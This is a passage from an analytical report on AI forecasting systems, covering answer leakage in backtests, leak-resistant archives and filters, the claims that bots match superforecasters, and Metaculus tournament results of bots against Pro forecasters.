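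- The model sees all of the roughly 100 pages per question. One that reads 15 articles would miss some of the leaks.
- The other 59% of questions gain nothing. In fact, about half of them had a page with major leakage that stopped short of giving the answer, if the ratings are right.
- All the questions are equally hard without leakage. The 0.242 comes only from questions with a page that gave the answer, and the rest may be easier or harder.

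How much leaks inflate a backtest's accuracy depends on both the amount of leakage and how predictable the outcome is without it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* compared ordinary date-filtered search with a version that also removed leaked claims. On US Supreme Court cases, leaked claims accounted for 32.5% of the influence on forecasts made with ordinary search. Removing them lowered the score (1 minus the Brier score) only from 0.835 to 0.818, because older rulings and legal texts already supported good forecasts. On basketball players' new contracts, leaked claims accounted for 61.7% of the influence, and removing them raised the average error from about 11% of the salary to about 31%. Some leaks may have come from the model remembering these rulings and contracts from training, rather than from search.

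Running the same system on past and future events measures the false gain directly. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for US financial forecasts, using three older models and three tasks: ranking shares by return, predicting how prices would react to events, and predicting company results. With unrestricted search, backtest scores differed from live scores by 0.120 on average. Rejecting pages published after the forecast date reduced the difference to 0.062, and having another model screen the remaining text reduced it to 0.029. Each task has its own score, so these differences can't be compared with Brier scores.

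For Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of price reactions, the date check alone made little difference. The backtest score was 0.231 higher than the live score with unrestricted search, 0.188 higher with the date check, and 0.008 higher with both the date check and the screening. The backtests and live tests each covered one week, and some weeks are easier to predict than others, so the individual gaps are uncertain. But the average gap shrank after each step, which suggests that a date check removes only about half of the problem. Murphy also uses a screening model and blocks the web pages that record each question's outcome.

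Because of leakage, Metaculus distrusts backtests as proof that any bot matches superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Comparisons between models in the same backtest are more reliable if all the models receive the same pages. If each model runs its own searches, one that is better at searching will also find more of the leaked answers.

### Questions that give away their own answers

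A backtest can leak answers even without search, because researchers can use only questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer must be No, because a Yes could not have been confirmed yet.

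The same reasoning applies to any question whose deadline is still in the future. Halawi and colleagues' test set included a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The question had resolved by January 2024, which was possible only if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that set had resolved early in this way. The figure was at least 10% in PROPHET, another set of forecasting questions. A forecaster can exploit this only if it knows or suspects that it is in a backtest, but a model fine-tuned on such questions could learn the pattern anyway.

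If the Brier score on 3.8% of questions improves from 0.25 to 0, the average score improves by about 0.01. That is small compared with the false gain from search, but it is about half of the 0.02 gap mentioned above.

Questions written from news articles after the event have a related weakness, because journalists report what happened far more often than what did not. One Daily Oracle question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues judge that more than 90% of the set is too specific in this way, though they admit the estimate is subjective. Pairing each Yes question with a No question, as Dai and colleagues did, does not make the questions less specific.

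To test how well a question's wording predicts its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on Daily Oracle's earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without any articles. It answered as many as 80% of the four-option questions correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, answered 61.8% of the 2024 ones correctly. The small model had no information about the outcomes, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. On yes-or-no questions, the same method was right only 55% of the time for Metaculus and 59% for the prediction market Manifold, not much better than guessing.

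News-based question sets also leave out questions people would have asked at the time. If a company closed in early 2025, few later articles mention it, so a program that writes questions from the news is unlikely to ask about its third-quarter revenue that year, which was zero. In 2024, that would have been a reasonable question.

Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question only if researchers could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the time they run the backtest. Under that rule, they could not use the question about the Queen until April 2026, when she would have turned 100, even though her death had settled the answer more than three years earlier.

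## Backtests built to keep later information out

The most reliable way to keep later pages out of a backtest is to save the pages before anyone knows the outcome. ForecastGym does this by recording searches on open questions. Tao and colleagues also tested Gemini on results that the search service Exa returned under a date filter after the outcomes were known. Gemini scored 0.080 with those results, compared with 0.218 with the results saved earlier. Exa's filter removed every page dated too late, but it let through the 61% of results that had no date.

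Recorded searches contain results only for queries that someone ran at the time, so other backtests use far more saved pages or stricter screening of the live web.

### Frozen copies of the web

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) gives each question its own offline collection of tens of thousands of web pages. FutureSearch builds each collection by sending research agents across the web at the time of the question and storing what they find, mostly news but also datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and an average of about 10,100 pages per question.

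Models search these pages through a program called RetroSearch. According to FutureSearch, each query goes through five steps:

1. The program runs the query on the live web, using a service that returns Google's results.
2. It looks for each result among its saved pages and in other archives.
3. It drops any result without a saved copy.
4. A simple language model writes new extracts from the saved text, so the forecaster never sees Google's current ones.
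5. The program returns the remaining results in Google's usual format.

The forecaster can't open pages from after the forecast date, but today's Google ranking still determines which saved pages it sees first. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that the ranking bias described earlier therefore remains. The same query can also return different results from one run to the next.

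Liptay and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this matters. They tested four models on the same questions in two ways. In one test, the models received research summaries that an earlier project had gathered from the live web for forecasts on open questions. In the other, they searched the frozen pages themselves. These are the Brier scores (lower is better):

| Model | Summaries from the live web | Own search of frozen pages |
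|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.163 | 0.165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.153 | 0.131 |

If the ranking revealed many outcomes, all four models should have done clearly better with their own searches, but only Opus did. Liptay and colleagues attribute Opus's gain to its research skill. That is plausible, but a model that searches well would also benefit more from a biased ranking.

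A snapshot can also leave out pages that a forecaster would have found at the time. Opus 4.6 ran eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them no run put the probability on the right side of 50%. The researchers can't tell whether the snapshot lacked the key page, the question was too hard or the outcome was unlikely.

A snapshot also doesn't stop a model from using outcomes it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 training cutoff, appeared to use later information on the October 2025 questions. Testing newer models therefore requires new questions, and FutureSearch has to collect the pages while those questions are still open.

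Wang and colleagues avoid that last constraint by using an archive that wasn't collected for particular questions. It holds about 20.1 million news pages that Common Crawl saved before 1 July 2026, plus the last version of 684 Wikipedia articles from before that date. The search program ranks pages using only word statistics from the archive, so later events can't affect the ranking either. The researchers can set questions for any past date the archive covers.

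The study tested eight models on 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. The next table shows some of its results, converted to Brier scores. "Screened web" means live search with a filter, which the next part of this section explains.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
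| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

Across all eight models, the archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain from using both sources. This is good evidence that search can help substantially without leakage. In the test described earlier, by contrast, leak-free pages improved the score by only 0.002. The amount of reading seems to matter, since Kimi and DeepSeek read the most pages and gained the most, while Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question on average.

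### Several filters in a row

A news archive lacks many company and regulatory pages, so Wang and colleagues added live web search with a screening step. A language model is given the current text of each page, but not the forecasting question or its answer, and judges whether all the text was public before the forecast date. If it judges that some was not, or the timing is unclear, the program withholds the whole page. This step withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When the researchers repeated 3,087 of the reviews with more reasoning, they found 14 pages (0.5%) that had passed but seemed to contain later information.

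All eight models did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, by about 0.007 Brier points on average. Some of this gain probably comes from useful pages that the archive lacks, since adding the web helped most on technology, health and culture. Leakage could account for at most the full 0.007 points, unless the screened web would be worse than the archive without leakage.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) also filters both search results and full pages. But its filter has access to the answer, according to Wang and colleagues, and it once withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. Removing correct predictions makes a backtest understate a forecaster's accuracy.

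Murphy combines four defences, each meant to catch what another misses:

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Date limit in the Brave search engine | Pages dated after the forecast date | Older pages with later updates |
| Gemini 3 Flash reads each result | Later events mentioned in the text | Leaks that the model overlooks |
| Date limits on data tools | Later prices, statistics and Wikipedia versions | Later revisions of earlier figures |
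| Blocked web addresses | The page that records the outcome | The same outcome reported elsewhere |

To check the second defence, Murphy had a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, review 2,272 search results. Grok classified 341 as leaks, and the filter had already removed 320 of them. The other 21 made up 1.5% of the results that the forecaster saw. The filter also kept 577 results that Grok classified as clean from the forecaster, or 30% of the clean results.

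Both models make mistakes. Gemini rejected a page about typical June weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025, and Grok flagged an old article on Ethiopia because of the title of a newer link.

Even a leakage rate of 1.5% can affect many questions, because a forecaster reads many results for each one. If leaks were spread at random, the chance of seeing at least one among *k* results would be

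1 − (1 − 0.015)^*k*

The forecaster saw about 18 results per question, which gives 24%. In the audit, 14 of the 76 questions with web searches (18%) had at least one flagged result. Murphy did not measure how much the flagged results changed the forecasts.

On 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, Murphy's system significantly outperformed two leading entries, Cassi and Foresight-32B, and did not differ significantly from Grok 4.20. On questions about data series such as share prices, its score was equivalent to a Brier score of 0.139, compared with 0.163 for Cassi. But Murphy's system ran after the outcomes were known, while the others had submitted their forecasts beforehand, so any remaining leakage could only help Murphy's system. Murphy says the results do not establish how well the system would forecast live.

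### Models trained only on older text

Filtering search results does not remove later information that a model learned in training. One solution is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. FutureSearch reports that the AI researcher Owain Evans has proposed training a model on data up to 2019 and asking it to predict events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers could then test its forecasts against several years of known history, if they also kept later information out of the model's searches and fine-tuning data.

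Training a model only on older text makes it less capable. Murphy gives the extreme example of Talkie, which was trained only on text up to 1930. It is very small, and it reasons and uses tools too poorly to forecast reliably. A model with a 2019 cutoff could be trained on far more text, but someone would have to pay to train it at a competitive size, and it would still lack everything written since.

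Using an older commercial model has a similar drawback. FutureSearch estimates that backtesting on events more than a year old would require the previous generation of models, which would drastically reduce quality. Such a test can show whether a forecasting method works over long periods, but not how well a current model would forecast.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

The best-documented claim that an AI system matches superforecasters comes from a backtest of Bridgewater's system. Alur and colleagues report that the two were statistically indistinguishable on ForecastBench, with the system slightly ahead (lower is better):

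| Question set | Bridgewater's system | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 498 ForecastBench questions | 0.108 | 0.111 | – |
| 602 questions from an updated version | 0.110 | 0.115 | – |
| 322 prediction markets, five dates each | 0.126 | – | 0.111 |

The superforecasters' score uses the median forecast for each question, from about eight people on average. On the first set, the system was ahead only after Platt scaling, which pushes forecasts away from 50%. Alur and colleagues also scaled the superforecasters' forecasts, which avoided FutureSearch's objection to the FiveThirtyNine comparison. Their system remained ahead even with the scaling setting that gave the superforecasters their best score.

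They also tried to measure leakage. They had a language model check the extracts from each search, and any passages the forecaster cited, for information from after the forecast date, and estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained some. They then recalculated the score in two ways, before applying the supervisor and Platt scaling. Removing every flagged response changed it from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on any question with five or more flags changed it to 0.1166.

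Both calculations depend on the checking model, which missed some leaks. When the researchers reviewed 502 search records by hand, they found 25 leaks, of which the model had caught 16. The other nine were among the 421 records it had passed, or 2.1% of them. That is higher than the 1.65% estimated for all results, although the two figures may count different things.

Undetected leakage could easily account for the system's small lead of 0.0034 per question. Leaked answers to seven questions that would otherwise get 50% forecasts would be enough to produce it. Turning a real deficit of 0.02 per question into that lead would take nearly 50 such answers. The evidence that the system was close to superforecasters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was better than them.

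Metaculus considers this the most careful of the parity claims but not conclusive, because the test was a backtest with acknowledged leakage, and the only live test covered 64 markets and compared the system with market prices, not superforecasters. Metaculus also noted that human experts were still ahead on live leaderboards in May 2026.

That last reason is weaker now, given the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement and the Metaculus Pros' narrow lead in the summer. Newer systems may have reached parity, but that would not show that Bridgewater's system had reached it in 2025.

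### Do gains in backtests carry over to live questions?

Several systems have results from both backtests and live forecasts. The backtest figures below come from the developers. Other organisations scored most of the live forecasts, though Bridgewater scored its own.

| System | Developer's backtest | Live results |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's system | 0.116, the best score on Bench to the Future 3 | 2nd of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament; 19th of 506 on ForecastBench |
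| Bridgewater's system | 0.108 on ForecastBench questions | 0.100 on 64 markets, against 0.111 for the market price |
| Foresight-32B | 0.179 on Metaculus questions, against 0.211 for a much larger model | Joint 5th on ForecastBench in April 2026 |
| Mantic's fine-tuned model | Rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus's baseline score | No separate live result |

FutureSearch has the most extensive record. It reports that its system also won three of eleven fortnightly Metaculus contests between June and October 2026 and finished in the top ten in seven others. A system that did well in the backtest only because of leakage would be unlikely to match those results.

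Foresight-32B, a fine-tuned model from Lightning Rod Labs, has more mixed live results. It ranked well on ForecastBench but did no better than a simple baseline in Murphy's comparison. The baseline copied the market price where there was one and otherwise used how often similar questions had resolved as Yes. Foresight also had the market price in its prompt, so its high rank doesn't show that the gain from fine-tuning carried over to live questions.

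*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a Thinking Machines guest post with Mantic, reports that fine-tuning brought Mantic's version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b level with the best general models in a backtest. On the baseline score, a constant forecast of 50% gets zero and a perfect forecaster gets 100. A forecaster who always answered 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved as Yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

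Mantic's forecasting system has also done well on live questions, beating the Metaculus community's combined forecast in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup. But the system that competed may not have used the fine-tuned model, so its success doesn't confirm that the 7.2-point gain holds on live questions.

A proper test of whether gains carry over would run the old and new versions of a system both in a backtest and on live questions. Metaculus did something similar with a prompt for GPT-4.1. In development, it scored forecasts by how closely they matched the community's instead of by actual outcomes, and the new prompt beat the original. In a live tournament with about 350 questions, the new prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the original 4.71. The scoring method used in development may explain the failure, but the result shows that an offline improvement can disappear on live questions.

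The direct evidence on backtests that use frozen pages comes from their developer, FutureSearch. Wildman and colleagues found that results from these backtests were comparable to those from forecasts made on open questions with live internet access. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) says that systems rank similarly in both kinds of test. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page also lists results from the third edition of the backtests, but it takes them from FutureSearch's website, so it is not an independent check.

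### Speed against certainty

Relying only on live tests would rule out every kind of leakage, including kinds nobody has thought of. It would also guard against overfitting, which happens when developers keep adjusting a system until it suits one set of questions. FutureSearch acknowledges that its benchmark carries this risk and treats live tournaments as the final test.

It also argues that live tests are too slow for development, because the news, the questions and the competing bots all change while a team waits for outcomes. Its backtest can grade 1,907 questions within hours, for about $2,000 with a leading model. The delay is an even bigger problem for training. The post *OpenForecaster* notes that a model learning from real future events would have to wait at least weeks for a useful signal.

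Live tests also have too few questions to detect small improvements. In a backtest on 1,810 questions, FutureSearch's system beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so it would be about 0.007 with 300 questions and 0.016 with 64. A season of a few hundred live questions would barely be enough to detect the lead.

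The larger sample let FutureSearch test details that a live tournament would probably miss. For example, GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 when it ran in its developer's own agent software, at about four times the cost. The same kind of change made no significant difference to Opus 4.8 at a matching level of effort.

The practical benefit of backtesting is still unproven. Metaculus reports that some strong bots were developed with backtesting, but that builders who do none have also remained competitive. Live tournaments have limits too. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, found that tournament results can be hard to extrapolate to real-world forecasting.

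## Live evidence from the Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus has run live tournaments for forecasting bots since the third quarter of 2024. Leakage can't affect the results, but the bots differ in model, search and harness, so it is hard to tell why one beats another. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which share a prompt and so allow some narrower comparisons.

### How the tournaments work

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a programme that combines a leaderboard of major models that all use one fixed prompt, tournaments for bots from outside developers, and human forecasts for comparison. The main tournament now takes place every four months and has a prize pool of $50,000. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Just over half were yes-or-no questions. The rest asked for a number,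 such as the average US petrol price in April, or a choice from several options.

A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and stayed open for 90 minutes. Only a bot's last forecast before the question closed counted, so the bot had to do all its research in those 90 minutes.

Ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each one and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. The bots had 90 minutes at the end of the Pros' three days, so both groups could use nearly the same news.

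Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own that season. A typical in-house bot searches for news once and puts a summary into a prompt of about 30 lines, along with the date, some background and the exact conditions for resolving the question. The prompt asks the model how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed, and tells it to give extra weight to the status quo. The bot gets five forecasts from its model and submits a combination of them. Metaculus leaves its own bots unchanged during a season, though outside developers may improve theirs.

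To compare a team of bots with the Pros, Metaculus takes the probability that each side gave to the actual outcome and calculates

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the Pros 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.75), or about −22. If it does not, the bots score 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.25), or about +47, because they gave the correct outcome a 40% chance and the Pros gave it 25%.

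Peer scores use the same scale but compare each participant with the average of the other participants instead of the Pros. The ten highest-ranked bots in spring 2026 averaged between 13 and 19 points per question. This means they put roughly 57% to 60% on the actual outcome where their competitors put 50%. Because the score is relative, a bot that never changes will score lower as its competitors improve.

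The format slightly favours bots on numeric questions. Metaculus says its software rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside a question's stated range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst errors. The website stops people from entering such forecasts. Some bots also gained points by concentrating their forecasts on whole numbers, which is hard to do by hand. Metaculus changed the format of the affected questions when it noticed.

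### Search services compared

In spring 2026, eleven of the in-house bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups. The bot that used Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the highest average peer score, 3.47, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.04 to 8.99. The one that used AskNews, a news search service, averaged 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). The AskNews bot had a higher average than eight of the others, including one that did no research. But its confidence interval overlapped with those of all but three of the eight. The exceptions were two bots that used the search company Exa and one that used Gemini 2.5 Pro's built-in search.

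Metaculus does not state the no-research bot's score, but the other figures limit what it could be. It was below 3.23, and its interval must have reached at least −0.29 to overlap with AskNews's. If the interval was as wide as Perplexity's, about 5.5 points either side, the bot averaged no lower than about −6, and AskNews led it by between zero and nine points per question.

That range is wide enough to include a useful gain from search. For yes-or-no forecasts near 50%, an improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score equals about two points on this scale. Halawi and colleagues' gain of 0.02 from retrieval would therefore be about four points, which a test with intervals this wide could easily miss. Two averages can also differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Because all the bots answered the same questions, testing the differences between their scores on each question would have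 been more sensitive than checking for overlap.

The no-research bot also had information beyond its memory, because it received the background text and even a question alone can reveal recent news. For example, one question asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, from which an older model could learn that such a designation was a current issue. The instruction to favour the status quo would also have helped a poorly informed model, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as No. Bridgewater's system did far worse without search, but its final step pushed forecasts away from 50%.

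DeepSeek-R1 was an old model by then, and Metaculus had already used it to compare search services in the second quarter of 2025. Its outdated knowledge should have made search more valuable, but a weaker model may make poorer use of what it finds. The result may not apply to current models, or to bots that keep searching after reading the first results.

Some search set-ups may have been no better than no search at all. The intervals for the two Exa bots and the Gemini bot all ended below −0.29, while the interval for the no-research bot extended above it. This fits Karkar and Chopra's finding that irrelevant or misleading news can make a forecast worse.

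Metaculus made similar comparisons in earlier seasons. In the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash compared AskNews with Perplexity and with an Exa search that GPT-4o directed. The order of the services has since depended on the season and the model:

| Season | Forecasting model | Highest score | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | OpenAI's o1 | AskNews | Perplexity Sonar Pro and Exa |
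| Second quarter 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | AskNews | Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro |
| Second quarter 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | Perplexity Sonar, then AskNews |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | AskNews |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Metaculus also changed the set-ups in the second quarter of 2025, when it began sending Perplexity and similar services the full details of each question instead of only the question itself.

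Metaculus's May 2026 study, *Does Your Bot's Search Provider Matter?*, covers the first two quarters and the autumn of 2025. No provider had a statistically significant advantage, and the leader changed from season to season. This is good evidence against relying on a single "best" provider. Search itself could still be valuable, because bots whose providers all find the same important articles will get similar scores however much those articles help.

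### Older models with current news

OpenAI's o3 forecast well with fresh news despite its old training data. In spring 2026 those data were at least 19 months old, going by the later of the two cutoffs that Alur and colleagues give. With AskNews and the shared prompt, o3 still ranked fourth of the 65 in-house bots, averaging 8.46 points (5.18 to 11.74). GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort led with 11.32, and the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.62 with high effort and 6.47 without it. The intervals overlap, so the exact order means little.

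A matching o3 bot without search would show how much the news contributed. The only no-research bot that Metaculus mentions ran on DeepSeek-R1.

GPT-4o also had current news, but its rank kept falling. Metaculus reports that its in-house GPT-4o bot placed 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. The bot changed only slightly, so most of the fall probably reflects stronger competitors. Ranks are a rough measure, though. The in-house Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot placed 13th, then 42nd, 34th and 54th.

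In the last of those seasons, o3 came second and GPT-4o came 82nd in the same tournament. Both used AskNews and the same prompt, and their stated training cutoffs are at most about seven months apart, which is too small a gap to explain a difference of 80 places. The more likely reason is that o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, made better use of the same kind of news.

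In spring 2026, Metaculus also ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.56 to 11.32, a gain of almost seven points, compared with the 0.24-point difference between Perplexity and AskNews. Results were mixed in the second quarter of 2025, when o3 did worse at high effort than at its normal setting.

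Better research may also help. In autumn 2025, an in-house bot that Metaculus labelled "research-only" placed tenth of 134, four places above the best standard in-house bot. Metaculus describes it as a modified bot with agentic search, and its name suggests that it relied on DeepNews, AskNews's research service, for the whole task. A four-place lead in one season is weak evidence, and no in-house bot reached the top ten in spring 2026.

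### Surveys of bot makers

After each season, Metaculus asks developers how they built their bots. It received 39 responses for autumn 2025, 29 of them from prize winners. Metaculus (2026) reports that bots with more research sources tended to have higher total scores, with a correlation of 0.42. Winners used an average of 1.75 sources and the others 1.00. Common combinations among winners included AskNews, Perplexity and a custom program for reading web pages.

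A correlation of 0.42 means that the number of sources accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores, and the sources may not be the cause. Developers who pay for several services probably also put more money and care into the rest of their bots. The winners' bots averaged about 28 model calls per question, against 7 for the others. The survey also used total scores, which favor bots that answer more questions, so a well-maintained bot that rarely crashed could rank higher for that reason alone.

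The link was weaker in the next season. For spring 2026, Metaculus used average scores per question and included only bots that had answered at least 100 questions. Among these 42 bots, the correlation between score and number of sources was 0.19, which could easily be due to chance. With samples this small, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.3 either way, so the two surveys are consistent with each other, and with either a modest benefit from extra sources or none.

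Among the autumn winners, bots that capped their forecasts to avoid extreme probabilities also did better (a correlation of 0.48), and so did those that explicitly calculated how often similar events had happened (0.38). In the spring survey, which compared all the qualifying bots, both correlations were close to zero.

The spring survey measured 33 features in all. These are the ones that concern research, with GPT-5.4 added for comparison:

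| Feature | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 makes the final forecast | 0.42 |
| Checks similar questions or prediction markets | 0.34 |
| Reads web pages directly (scraping) | 0.33 |
| Uses OpenAI's web search | 0.27 |
| Researches sub-questions | 0.24 |
| Number of research sources | 0.19 |
| Uses AskNews | 0.06 |
| Uses Perplexity | −0.11 |
| Uses Exa | −0.20 |

None of the 33 features was statistically significant after a correction for the number tested. The sample is also unrepresentative because prize winners had to respond to receive their money and other developers did not.

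The result for scraping is still plausible, because several developers gave a reason for it. Many questions link to the page that will be used to resolve them, such as a government data series, and a news search may never return that page. One developer told Metaculus that the team took a few days to realise its bot should read those links, and that not reading them was "definitely a major disadvantage" until then. Another advised others to make sure their bots could read such links, since search services may not index them. A third thought that reasoning was largely solved and that the main bottleneck was getting all the necessary information to the bot accurately. These comments are consistent with Tao and colleagues' finding that models lost more accuracy by missing public information than by misjudging it.

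### The record against the Pros

The comparison with the Pros uses a team of the best bots, which Metaculus now chooses by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer. This keeps luck on the shared questions from influencing the selection. For yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The team has trailed the Pros in all six comparisons:

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval | Pros significantly ahead? |
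|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | No |

The summer interval is an estimate based on the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. A score of −20 means the bots typically put about 18% less probability on the actual outcome than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%. At −1.25 the difference is about 1%, and at −0.26 it is negligible.

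These results do not prove that the Pros and the bots are now equal. The summer interval is consistent with a real lead of about six points for either side, and the change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the average difference was close to zero.

A single surprising result can shift a season's average. One early question was whether any Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest, the Quarterly Cup, in the first quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports that the Pros put the chance at 0.7% and the bots at 81%, and a bot did finish in the top 100. The Pros had looked up the bots' ranks at the time, 277th and 299th, and relied on them too heavily. The bots had failed to find their own ranks and were generally optimistic about AI. If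 those figures were the two teams' forecasts, the bots would score 475 points on this question, enough to raise their average over 100 questions by nearly five points. The better-informed side made the worse forecast, so a few results like this can hide the value of good research.

Individual Pros have also lost most of their lead over individual bots. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished ahead of every bot on the shared questions. Nine did so in spring 2026, and only four did in summer 2026, though Pros still took six of the top ten places that summer. These rankings are noisier than the team comparison because luck can move any one of the many participants up or down.

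Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August, before it ended. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots, and had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement about ForecastBench also suggests that AI can compete with strong human forecasters.

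Standard in-house bots have done less well in the Cup than their overall ranks suggest. One that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. But many entrants answer only a few questions, and among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place is below the middle.

### Why the gap closed

The bot team's score improved by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Based on the two intervals, chance alone is very unlikely to explain this change. However, the spring score is not a statistically clear improvement on the −8.9 of late 2024.

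The early seasons also had slightly different rules, with only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus' *Q4 AI Benchmarking* notes that the bot "team" in the fourth quarter of 2024 was a single bot. Using only one bot probably lowered the team's score by a few points. In spring 2026, the top bot scored −4.5 against the Pros on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots lowers the score, and a team of all 274 bots in summer 2026 scored −12.1.

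Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions in 2025, and the bots did especially badly on multiple choice that year. The Pros told Metaculus they had improved by learning to work as a team. Both changes may have widened the gap between bots and Pros before it closed.

Changes in the mix of question types explain little of the bots' later improvement. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple choice. The spring 2026 mix would have raised their average that quarter only from −20.0 to −18.7. By spring 2026, they had improved on all three types, to −2.5, +3.5 and −5.0 respectively.

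Access to search can't explain the improvement either, because the leading bots already had it. Three of the ten bots in the 2025 team were in-house bots that used AskNews. That season's winning bot, from a developer called Panshul42, had switched to a research process of six or seven steps that ran Google searches and read the pages. If search contributed to the later gain, it was because the bots used it better.

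Newer models probably account for a large part of the gain. Metaculus estimates that the best models improve by about 0.9 peer points a month with a simple prompt. Over the roughly nine months between the two seasons, that comes to about eight points, less than half of the change. This estimate includes any improvement in how well the models use the news they receive.

Harnesses also seem to have become more useful. In the second quarter of 2025, few bots clearly beat an in-house bot with the same model. Panshul42's bot scored 5,899 points in total, not significantly more than the in-house o3 bot's 5,131. By the autumn, the top five bots with harnesses beat their simpler in-house equivalents by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus equates this with about nine months of progress in models, although at 0.9 points a month, models would take about six to twelve months to improve that much.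 The gain from a typical harness is probably smaller, because these results come from the five most successful bots, some of which will have been lucky.

The falling rank of the in-house bots seems to support the same conclusion. The best standard in-house bot placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. But outside developers can switch to newer models during a season. The ten best bots in the spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or later in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. None of the twelve best in-house bots used GPT-5.4, so some of the outside bots' lead may come from their models rather than their harnesses.

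Newer models and better harnesses could together account for most of the 18.8 points. But the estimates can't be added together, because peer scores compare a bot with other bots and head-to-head scores compare it with the Pros.

Nearly every successful harness includes search, but how much of the gain comes from search is unknown. The winning bot in spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research in parallel. According to its developer, it uses AskNews, two Perplexity services and GPT-5's web search, and it takes screenshots of the pages that will decide each question. It also combines several forecasts and checks them for errors before submitting. Metaculus repeats this description but does not credit any part of it for the bot's success. Measuring the effect of the research would require entering the same bot with and without it in the same season.

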